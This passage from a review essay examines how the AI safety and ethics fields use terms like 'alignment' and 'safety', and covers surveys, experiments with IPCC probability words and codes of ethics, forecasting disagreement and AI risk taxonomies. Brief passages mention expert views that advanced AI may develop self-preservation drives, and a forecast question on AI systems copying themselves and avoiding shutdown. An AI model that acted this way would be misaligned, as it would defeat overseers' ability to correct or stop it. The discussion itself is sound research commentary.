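The check also included only 100 of the papers that the model had scored as disengaged. If the model was wrong about 2% of all the papers in that group, it misclassified about 67 papers, more than the whole bridging category contains. The proportions among the rare modes are therefore less certain than the broad finding that most papers have little to do with the other field.

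Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scales can't detect a refusal, because any paper with two low scores counts as disengaged. Someone who writes about making an image classifier cope with noisy pictures has no obvious reason to discuss discrimination or the politics of AI. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, while none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. Without knowing how often papers in two other neighbouring fields, such as economics and sociology, engage with each other, it is hard to tell whether 95.4% is alarming or ordinary.

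The rare modes are more informative about attitudes. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics conferences, and some of them argue that people who worry about losing control of AI believe deployed systems have abilities that they often lack. Of the 59 bridging papers, 38 were safety papers. Safety papers also mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, although 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never refer to the other field.

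Outright rejection is uncommon even in this small group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another language model to classify the positions the 163 papers took on particular risks and remedies. It classed 71% as endorsements, 26% as qualified acceptance and just over 1% as opposition. Nobody checked this coding independently, so it is suggestive at best.

The two fields also ask different questions under the same headings. Both study how to make AI systems intelligible, but ethics researchers ask whether a person affected by a decision gets an explanation they can act on, whereas safety researchers study a model's internal workings so that they can monitor and control it. Ethics researchers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability, and safety researchers mostly treat it as a way to keep systems robust. Both want to know where training data came from, ethics researchers for accountability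 and safety researchers because data affects what a model can do and what it memorises. A joint workshop on "governance" or "interpretability" could easily fill its programme even if the two groups had come to discuss different problems.

### Why the fields meet at "value alignment"

The two fields engage each other most directly over value alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at two kinds of remedy connected with it: moral reasoning, which they associate with ethics, and reward modelling (training a model to predict what people prefer), which they associate with safety. Each appears in about 10% of disengaged papers. Of the 59 bridging papers, 18 (31%) deal with moral reasoning and 15 (25%) with reward modelling. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 10 (31%) deal with moral reasoning and 12 (38%) with reward modelling.

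Researchers cooperate and argue over the same material. The bridging papers typically apply a technique from safety research to a question from ethics, such as whose values a system should follow. The confrontational papers object to this step, and some question whether plural, contested values can be combined into a single target.

The history of the word "alignment" helps explain how both fields came to use it. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, published *Creating Friendly AI*, and for some years people in his circle called their goal "friendly AI". By 2014, the institute he had co-founded had a research agenda titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Around the same time, the computer scientist Stuart Russell was writing about "value alignment". "AI alignment" became the usual phrase a couple of years later.

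"Friendly" describes the machine, while "aligned" describes the machine's relation to something else. This difference probably mattered, because people can choose what that something else is. Yudkowsky's group meant the interests of humanity in the face of a superintelligence. The InstructGPT team meant the user's instructions, and could then use the word for a chatbot that answered questions helpfully.

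According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property that one could verify, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective represents. The term first named a problem about hypothetical machines. About ten years later it covered product quality, social justice and human survival, and a researcher in any of these areas could sincerely claim to work on alignment.

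Chalmers's method suggests that a better definition of value alignment would end only part of the argument over it. If both sides stopped using the term, the confrontational authors could still say that no fair procedure exists for turning the conflicting values of millions of people into one training signal, and the bridging authors could still reply that some procedures are fairer than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh seem to accept this. Besides proposing joint research, they ask for a shared vocabulary of disagreement. Unlike most other glossaries, it would be meant to help people argue, by separating disputes about facts from conflicts of value.

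### Safety, security and the engineers' objection

The meaning of "safety" has also widened. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* traces the term to discussions of superintelligence from the mid-2000s. In 2016, the influential paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used it to mean preventing accidents in machine learning, and treated protection against attackers as a related field. By 2025, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, included malicious use under safety.

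Suppose an attacker tricks a chatbot into writing malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. This isn't a safety problem under the 2016 usage, because it wasn't an accident, but it is under the usage of the International AI Safety Report. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* separates safety from security by intention, so it would call this a security failure, though one that may cause the kind of harm safety researchers want to prevent.

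Khlaaf instead follows the practice of systems engineers, defining safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings and security as preventing people or conditions outside a system from harming it. By these definitions, tricking the chatbot is a security matter, but the damage to the hospital is a safety matter, whatever anyone intended. She therefore argues that teams trying to find out what harm a model could do should use the risk assessments of safety engineering, because threat modelling, the usual security method, starts from how to protect the system itself. If two companies adopted different definitions, they could assign the hospital case to staff with different training and methods.

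Khlaaf also rejects defining safety as preventing accidents caused by failures, because it is often hard to link a single failure to an accident. Safety engineers start from hazards instead. She made this case in 2023, but in 2025 *AI Safety vs. AI Security* still defined safety by the absence of intent. That is only one later paper, but it shows that researchers don't automatically adopt a more established field's definition.

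Separating AI safety from AI security can also erase the boundary between safety and ethics. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* counts a medical system with built-in biases as unsafe because the bias is unintended. Most ethics researchers would call that a fairness problem. If everyone adopted the definition, a good part of AI ethics would become AI safety, and the people doing that work might not welcome the change.

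### What experts know and what they mean

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew a series of technical terms. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds were academics and only about ten were safety researchers.

One of his terms was "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field reports that 63% of the experts had either never heard of the term or only heard of it, which means that 37% knew at least a little about it. But his abstract puts the share who had heard of it at 21%, and both figures can't be right, since anyone who knew a little about the term must have heard of it. The detailed results also show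 that 58% had little or no familiarity with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check) and that 33% had little or no familiarity with "the AI alignment problem".

Some of this is ordinary specialisation. More than 40% were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard idea in machine learning theory, and safety researchers tended to know such terms less well than their colleagues did.

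Field found two clusters of opinion. Some experts see AI as a tool people can control, and tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expect advanced systems to behave like agents with drives of their own. The first group was less familiar with safety concepts, and Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin by establishing those concepts. But the survey doesn't show whether learning the concepts made people worry or worried people sought out the literature. The response rate was 10%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

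Measuring how many people recognise a field's jargon can also make two groups look further apart than their beliefs are. Field asked the experts whether drives towards self-preservation and control would spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 51% agreed. This idea is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, but only 37% knew that term even a little. At least one expert in seven therefore accepted something like the idea without really knowing its name.

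Experts also disagreed about artificial general intelligence when they were all given the same definition of it. Field defined it as systems better than the best human scientists at research in science and engineering, and 42% of the experts agreed that it was too far away to worry about. He had no comparison group without a definition, so we don't know whether opinions would otherwise have differed more.

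Some apparent disagreement may also come from how the questions were worded. Field found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the percentages cover the same people, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may have thought the risks exaggerated but still serious enough to deserve attention, a consistent view that doesn't fit the labels "concerned" and "unconcerned".

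The same problem affects "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that definitions of "doom" vary, though they generally cover human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating the number. Two researchers might both expect a 5% chance of extinction and a further 15% chance that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. If one counted only extinction as doom and the other counted both outcomes, they would report 5% and 20% despite having the same forecast.

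Different definitions of "doom" probably don't explain the most extreme disagreements, though. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Their estimates would be far apart under any of the usual definitions.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly to learn why the field does so little research with human participants. Technical researchers reported less collaboration across disciplines than researchers in social science or governance did. This fits the publication records, but other answers suggest more common ground. Researchers across disciplines largely agreed on how serious four possible harms of AI were, including human extinction and the erosion of human skills. And 77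 of the 93 said they worked in more than one area.

Some interviewees told Bo and colleagues that the safety and ethics communities have compatible goals and differ mainly in their methods. One philosopher found it hard to locate the right experts on the other side. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of a conference meant to bring the two communities together, so they probably heard from the members of each who were friendlier to the other. Even among these participants, one said that year's attempts at bridging hadn't really worked, and another complained that the safety groups had the money and the presence.

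Vocabulary came up in the interviews, but rarely as the main obstacle. One technical researcher suggested that safety researchers would find studies of human–computer interaction more appealing with different terms and a different stated motivation. Another said that the hard part of his work was defining what counts as a bad output, which his own research had taken as given. When Bo and colleagues asked what held back research with human participants, respondents rated lack of time and lack of funding highest. The list of obstacles didn't include differences in terminology, so we don't know how they would have ranked.

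Field asked how well respondents knew certain terms, and Bo and colleagues asked which methods and harms people took seriously. Neither asked people to define "alignment" or "safety" and then compared the answers, which is an important gap for anyone planning a glossary. An expert who ticks "know it well" next to "the AI alignment problem" may be thinking of chatbots that ignore instructions or of machines that resist being switched off.

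### How much experts think a standard terminology would help

In the ranking of AI security priorities by Gekker and colleagues, a standard taxonomy came ninth for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. Its average importance score was 15.2, compared with 35.2 for the tenth item.

These numbers look more exact than they are. The 14 workshop participants rated each proposal from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. They then calculated

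$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

where seven other experts estimated the effort, and the researchers counted existing efforts themselves. The taxonomy scored 0.51 and actually came tenth. It moved up to ninth because the published table leaves out security auditing, which had placed second and also appeared among the most important items.

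One participant's rating could have changed the taxonomy's rank considerably. If all 14 participants rated it and one had given it a 5 instead of a 4, its average importance would have risen by about 6.4 and its cost-effectiveness would have risen to about 0.73, enough for sixth place. A change in the other direction would have dropped it out of the top ten. The safest reading is that the panel thought a standard terminology was worth having and fairly easy to produce, but less important than several other things.

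Some of the people who ran the exercise also had commercial interests in its outcome. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems for developers and governments, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclose that several recommendations, including those on security testing, auditing and standards, could enlarge these companies' markets. They don't list the taxonomy among these, and it seems unlikely to make anyone much money, but its rank still depends on how it compares with the items that could bring in business. RAND, the research organisation that co-led the work, told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for signs of influence.

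Gekker and colleagues propose several projects that would fill gaps in the existing surveys. They want large surveys of how researchers, policymakers and companies use key terms, so that glossary writers can find the most harmful confusions. They also propose workshops where researchers from security, safety, alignment and ethics write down where they agree and where they still differ. For terms that several audiences need, they suggest layered explanations, with a simple definition for the public and a stricter one for specialists.

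Their proposal to test comprehension is the most useful of these for judging whether shared vocabularies work. The people who write a glossary are the least likely to notice that it is unclear. Testing it on readers from different backgrounds would show whether the definitions improved understanding, and whether they helped lawyers as much as engineers. The test would work best if some readers were not given the glossary, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

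## Controlled experiments: do agreed terms and codes change understanding or decisions?

Publication records can't show what would have happened if two groups had shared their terms from the start. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving a definition or a code to some people but not others, as in the comprehension tests that Gekker and colleagues want. The experiments below deal with abstract puzzles, climate reports, ethical codes and forecasts. None tested a glossary of AI terms, so applying most of them to AI takes some judgement.

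### Names that two people make for themselves

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how people settle on names for things that have none. They seated pairs of students at tables with a screen between them. Both students had the same 12 cards, showing abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle game tangram. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in a particular order. Each of the eight pairs did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

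Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director began with a long description of a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The director's speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures overall.

Some of the saving may not have come from shared names. Directors used fewer words as each round went on, perhaps because fewer cards remained to be confused. If that were the only reason, the drop within a round would have been as large in the last round as in the first, but it shrank from 4.6 words per card position to 0.4. This suggests that by then the pairs were relying on names they had already accepted. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding that speakers shorten their descriptions only if the listener can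 reply, so repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough. Eight pairs is a small sample, but *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) lists several other studies that found the same shortening.

Agreeing on terms was much easier for the students in this task than it is for AI researchers. Both students wanted the same result, had the figures in front of them, and learned after each round which cards they had got wrong, whereas two researchers who use "alignment" differently get no such correction.

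The names also worked less well for people outside the pair. In a later version of the task, Michael Schober and Clark had a third person listen to the whole conversation and try to arrange the same figures. These overhearers made more mistakes than the matchers. Most readers of a glossary are in a similar or worse position, since they see the definitions without hearing the committee argue about them. This is a reason to involve the intended users in writing a glossary. We can't tell from this how well a ready-made list would work, because Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs didn't test one.

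### Probability words with official definitions

Psychologists have tested a list of terms from climate science that is much closer to a glossary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors this list, which assigns fixed meanings to probability words. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

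Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. A control group of 65 got no guidance. Another 67 saw the IPCC's official table and could reopen it at any time. The other 91 saw a numerical range next to the probability term in each sentence, either the official range or a narrower one within it.

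The table made little difference. Budescu and colleagues called an answer consistent if the volunteer's whole range fell within the official one. Averaged over the four terms, 6.1% of answers were consistent without the table and 13.5% with it. For "very likely", the figures were 3.1% and 6.0%. This is a strict standard, since an answer of "85% to 99%" would be only partially consistent. But even with the table, 27% of answers fell entirely outside the official range.

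Putting numbers in the sentence helped more. In the groups that saw numbers there, 41% of best estimates fell outside the official range, compared with 53% in the other two groups. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17% instead of 33%. But the sentences gave figures of 10% or less, so at least half of these readers chose an estimate that contradicted the number in the sentence.

It isn't clear why. Budescu and colleagues had rewritten four sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely", and some ended up with awkward double negatives, such as a claim that it is very unlikely that heat waves will not become more frequent. These may have confused readers, though the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Some volunteers may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of the authors', but their answers weren't consistently related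 to their environmental attitudes.

The assignment to groups was also imperfect because the first 79 volunteers could only be placed in the two groups without numbers in the text, so the comparison is partly between early and late volunteers. A much larger study makes this less worrying. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a 2014 experiment by Budescu and three colleagues, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples of people in 17 languages. They randomly assigned people to see either the IPCC's sentences with its table or sentences with the numbers built in.

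In every sample, people took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%. Adding numbers to the words brought readers closer to the official meanings and roughly doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms. It also made interpretations more similar across languages, which matters for any international vocabulary because translation can add to the confusion. *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of the British and Chinese public, found that Chinese readers departed further from the IPCC's meanings and varied more among themselves.

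The IPCC could also move its definitions closer to how readers already understand the phrases. Budescu describes an analysis that derived new cut-off points from the everyday meanings Americans gave the four phrases. He and his colleagues then rescored British and Australian readers' interpretations of the IPCC's sentences. About 40% matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones, so most still fell outside both. Because the interpretations were the same, the whole improvement came from changing the definitions. This approach would be harder to use for "alignment", which has at least three established meanings, because a definition closer to one group's usage could be further from another's.

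IPCC authors disagreed about what to do with the 2014 results. Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) quoted Shreekant Gupta, who thought the panel should consider them carefully, and N. H. Ravindranath, who saw no need for change. Ravindranath said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because policymakers may have been under what Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone reads a word as they do and so see nothing to object to. According to Dethier (2023), the IPCC's next major report took the same approach as the one before it. The IPCC's vocabulary has thus stayed in use for decades despite doing rather badly at producing a common understanding, at least among the general public.

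### What a numerical definition leaves out

People can agree on the number a word stands for and still take different messages from it. In 2025, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues published eight experiments with 4,150 participants on the IPCC's use of "unlikely" in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, they told 481 British residents about a scientist who described a temperature rise either as "unlikely" or as "a small possibility".

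Readers gave the two phrases similar probabilities, about 24% and 19%. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". In another part of the experiment, participants saw a graph of how many climate models predicted each level of sea-level rise and chose a level to complete a sentence. 60% chose a level that no model had predicted when the sentence called the rise "unlikely", compared with 11% when it said there was "a small possibility" of the rise.

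The choice of phrase may also affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". But in one of their own experiments, the wording of a warming forecast didn't affect how concerned readers were. Readers did think more scientists agreed when the forecast gave the probability as 10–33% than when it said "unlikely".

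Language models now pass on many statements of this kind. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that they interpret probability words largely as people do, with deviations that vary by model and prompt. They presumably share some human misunderstandings too, and a chatbot's summary may not preserve a report's official definitions.

### A proposal to use the same words for AI risk

In an August post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI alignment, the pseudonymous Egg Syntax (2024) suggested that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in public statements about risk. The post, *AIS terminology proposal*, argued that most disagreement among the public comes from honest confusion and that clearer language would help. The IPCC's terms seemed a natural choice because climate scientists had used them for 30 years in a controversial field.

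The experiments suggest that the terms are still unclear to the public despite long use. The post's author thought it was usually best to give only the number, and wanted standard words only where writers would use words anyway. A commenter suggested putting the range in brackets after each term instead of relying on a table. The author agreed that this was often better, and Budescu also recommends it.

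Under the IPCC's definitions, an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Budescu wants ranges that don't overlap, so that each probability has one word. *AIS terminology proposal* defends the overlap, arguing that researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that its probability is between 56% and 70%. That may well be true, but a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the writer considered "very likely" and rejected it.

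Very small probabilities are a more serious problem for AI. The lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so the same term describes a one-in-200 chance of human extinction and a one-in-a-million chance. The post acknowledges this difficulty and says writers should probably use numbers for such extreme estimates.

Other probability scales are also in use. One commenter noted that the British government tends to use its own yardstick, whose ranges don't overlap, and another noted that the writer Gwern uses a third list. A researcher who adopted the IPCC's words would therefore still have to translate them for British officials. The author had promised to make the proposal firmer if nobody raised a convincing objection. In April 2026 the post still called its list an "initial proposal" and named no organisation that had adopted it. Individual writers may have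 used the terms anyway, but the terms can't become a convention unless people see others using them.

### A code of ethics next to the question

Ethical codes are supposed to change decisions as well as understanding. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, says its code is a basis for ethical decision making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code changes decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

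The researchers asked each participant to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short stories about ethical problems and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the stories came from questions programmers had posted online, and two resembled well-known scandals.

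McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any story between participants who saw the code of ethics and those who didn't, for students or professionals. One story resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's engineers wrote software that recognised official tests and cut pollution only during them. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics (43%) were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it (38%).

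The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect, though. If opinion on a story is evenly split, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 27 percentage points among the professionals (groups of 49 and 56) or 35 points among the students. On a story about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 59% of those who didn't. A real 12-point effect would be well worth having, but this study could easily have missed it. On other stories there was little room for improvement. For example, nearly all the students in both groups refused to take a company's data home on a personal hard drive.

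The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the study tests whether the ACM's code adds anything to a general statement about ethics, not whether mentioning ethics has any effect. McNamara and colleagues tracked whether students opened the code, and the result held after they excluded two who seemed not to have looked at it. They didn't track the professionals, some of whom may have skipped the code.

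The participants only said what they would do, and people may claim to be more honest than they are. A code might matter more at work than in a questionnaire, because an employee could cite it to a manager when refusing an order. It could also matter less, because an employee who refuses might lose their job. The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), goes further than the evidence. In the release, Murphy-Hill says more carefully that the team was unable to find any effect.

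Earlier research was mixed. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. They cite one other null result and six studies from other fields in which people making simulated decisions made fewer unethical choices when there was a code. Codes may work in some workplaces and not others, or journals may have been more willing to publish positive results, but the list of studies isn't enough to tell which.

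Knowing about a real scandal seemed to make more difference than the code. When asked whether they recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of them would have written the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the study didn't randomly assign students to know about the case, and those who follow such news may differ in other ways. McNamara and colleagues suggest showing developers how their own decisions resemble infamous cases. A new experiment could test this by telling half the participants the Volkswagen story.

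### Moral reminders and real cheating

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely tested actual behaviour in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008). They asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. The students then looked for pairs of numbers that added up to 10 in a series of grids, and had a chance of being paid for each grid they solved. Some marked their own work and could claim more than they had solved.

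Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solved grids on average. Many people took this to mean that reminders of moral rules make people more honest, even without enforcement. If that were right, ethical frameworks could increase honesty with little effort, through a short reminder before a decision.

In 2018 Bruno Verschuere, Ewout Meijer and colleagues published 25 replications of the experiment, run in different laboratories using the same preset procedure. Their main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. Those who recalled the Ten Commandments claimed on average 0.11 more solved grids than those who recalled books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The interval is consistent with a very small benefit, but not with one near the original 1.45.

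The original paper also reported that students cheated less after signing a statement that the test fell under their university's honour system. Signing such a statement is closer to adopting a professional code, but the replication project didn't test its effect. The failed replication is still a good reason not to rely on a reminder alone. It is consistent with the weak results for the ACM code and with Farrell and Rabin's analysis of promises that nobody checks. It provides little evidence about codes that an employer enforces.

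### Disagreement after everyone accepts the definition

Some disagreements about AI risk might go away if people defined their terms and talked for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested this in 2023 and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists in AI or related risks, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

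The institute gave both groups the same definition of existential catastrophe. The definition covered human extinction and a collapse in which the world's population or economic output stayed below a stated level for at least a million years. Participants then spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds.

The two groups hardly converged. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Since both groups were estimating the same carefully defined event, different meanings of "existential catastrophe" can't explain a gap that large. The experts in Field's survey likewise disagreed about artificial general intelligence despite sharing a definition of it.

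The two groups largely agreed about what would happen in the next few years, but disagreed about how quickly powerful AI would arrive and change the world, how well people would adapt to it, and which side needed to produce more evidence. The sceptics thought that predicting such an extreme outcome required a very strong case. One of the best questions the groups found for narrowing the gap was whether independent evaluators would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

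Changing the question made a much bigger difference. When the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population and very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. A sceptic and a worried expert who argue about whether AI is "a serious risk to humanity" may be talking partly about different periods and harms. If they separated the two questions, they would see that they nearly agree about the thousand-year one and are far apart on the other.

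This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, and it had no comparison group that answered the questions without the long discussion. We can't tell from it how a typical pair of AI researchers would respond. But the forecasts are a useful check on the probability words defined in *AIS terminology proposal*, where both 20% and 0.12% count as "unlikely". If each group had used that word for its estimate of catastrophe by 2100, they would have seemed to agree, even though one estimate was more than 160 times the other.

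## Comparisons of taxonomies: dozens of lists of AI risk and attempts to join them

People building a taxonomy of harm have to choose what to sort by before they can define its categories, whereas defining a probability word only requires choosing a range on one scale. For example, if a chatbot invents a legal precedent and a lawyer cites it in court, one taxonomy could correctly put this under misinformation, another under unreliable systems, and a third under excessive trust in machines.

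People who build a taxonomy usually collect examples of harm, decide how much detail makes a separate risk, choose a sorting principle and define the categories. They then test the categories on more examples and revise the ones that don't work. Sorting by cause groups harms that people might prevent in the same way, and sorting by consequence groups harms that do similar damage. If a second lawyer deliberately told the chatbot to make up a precedent, the consequence would be the same, since both courts would read about a case that never happened. The causes would differ, and so would the remedies, because a more accurate model could have prevented the first lawyer's mistake but wouldn't stop the second lawyer from trying to deceive the court.

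Ideally, a taxonomy would place every harm in exactly one category. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, observed that many published taxonomies let a risk fall into several categories in order to cover more risks, while others have less overlap but omit some risks. Few explain how their authors would revise them.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues' repository, based at MIT, is a database of risks that other people have listed, with two taxonomies for sorting them. They wanted to reduce the confusion caused by using the same name for different risks, or different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens.

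They began with 17,288 records of documents that might classify AI risks and screened 7,945, stopping when their software indicated that the rest were unlikely to be relevant. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43, from which they extracted 777 risks, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE). The database had grown to over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), and to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by the March 2026 version of the paper. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives figures consistent with the March 2026 version.

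Experts recommended all 31 of the later documents and nine of the original 43, which together make up more than half of the collection. The collection may therefore favour frameworks that people close to the project already knew.

The 1,725 entries are also not all distinct risks. Slattery and colleagues counted both categories and subcategories, so "privacy risks" and "leaking sensitive information" can be two entries. A risk that appears in ten frameworks can presumably be counted ten times.

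To build each taxonomy, the team took an existing one, tried to fit the extracted risks into it, and changed it where they didn't fit. The causal taxonomy has three questions:

- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- Intent: was the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option. Slattery and colleagues could apply this taxonomy to 1,480 of the entries. For 21% of those, they chose "other" as the entity, either because the source was ambiguous or because the risk came from humans and AI systems acting together. The honest lawyer's invented precedent would probably count as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment. But someone who thought the lawyer should have checked the precedent could reasonably choose "other" as the entity.

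The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Some categories depend on the causes of risks, although Slattery and colleagues say the taxonomy sorts risks by their effects. For example, the subdomain for false information covers what systems produce "inadvertently", so the dishonest lawyer's fake precedent belongs under malicious actors even though it misled the court in the same way.

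The honest lawyer's case could go under false information, lack of robustness or overreliance, so two careful people might sort it differently.

The repository is more helpful with the two meanings of "privacy", because it has one subdomain for leaked or inferred personal information and another that includes malicious surveillance. It also shows which topics most lists leave out. Only 3% of the frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention risks from interactions between AI systems.

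Even the project's own numbering is inconsistent. The MIT web page lists fraud as subdomain 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3, while the March 2026 paper reverses them, so an auditor who recorded only "4.2" could mean either.

In *AI Risk Atlas*, a paper from IBM, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier catalogues, including MIT's, for lacking connections to existing classifications. Such connections matter because a company that has already labelled its tests and datasets in one set of terms can't easily switch to another. The criticism is a little unfair to MIT's repository, which assigns most entries to a subdomain. But the repository puts 1,506 entries into 24 subdomains, an average of about 63 each, so entries from two frameworks that share a subdomain concern the same subject but not necessarily the same risk. The repository is therefore better for finding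 out what others have listed than for translating one list into another.

### Three ways of joining the lists

Crosswalks between every two of the 74 frameworks would require 74 × 73 / 2 = 2,701 tables, while mapping each framework to one central list would require only 74. This is a good reason to build a consolidated taxonomy or ontology, although translating through a central list can lose detail.

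IBM's AI Risk Atlas brings known AI risks together in a single taxonomy. Bagehorn and colleagues drew on research, real examples and expert advice to build it, and hoped it would give people a shared vocabulary. The 2025 version groups risks by where they originate: inputs, inference (the model's operation), outputs, or non-technical matters. In the Atlas, the invented precedent is a "hallucination", which belongs to the "robustness" group under output risks. Its entry explains why hallucination is a concern and lists related terms from other frameworks. These include "confabulation", NIST's word for much the same thing, and "overreliance", from a list of security risks by OWASP, a group that publishes guidance on software security.

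Confabulation and overreliance are related to hallucination in different ways, because the chatbot confabulates and the lawyer relies on it too much. A company that read "related" as "equivalent" might think it had dealt with overreliance by adding a filter for false statements, even if its lawyers still checked nothing. Nor does the fact that both terms relate to hallucination make confabulation a kind of overreliance.

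Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, chose an ontology. Their AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) contains 56 general concepts and the relations that connect them. The companion Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) has 402 more specific terms, including 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk. Here is one way to record the invented precedent using AIRO's concepts:

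| AIRO concept | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI system | Chatbot for legal research |
| AI user | The lawyer |
| AI subject | The client |
| Risk source | The model writes plausible text without checking it |
| Risk | The chatbot invents a precedent |
| Consequence | The law firm files a false citation |
| Impact | The client loses the case |
| Risk control | Someone looks up every citation before filing |

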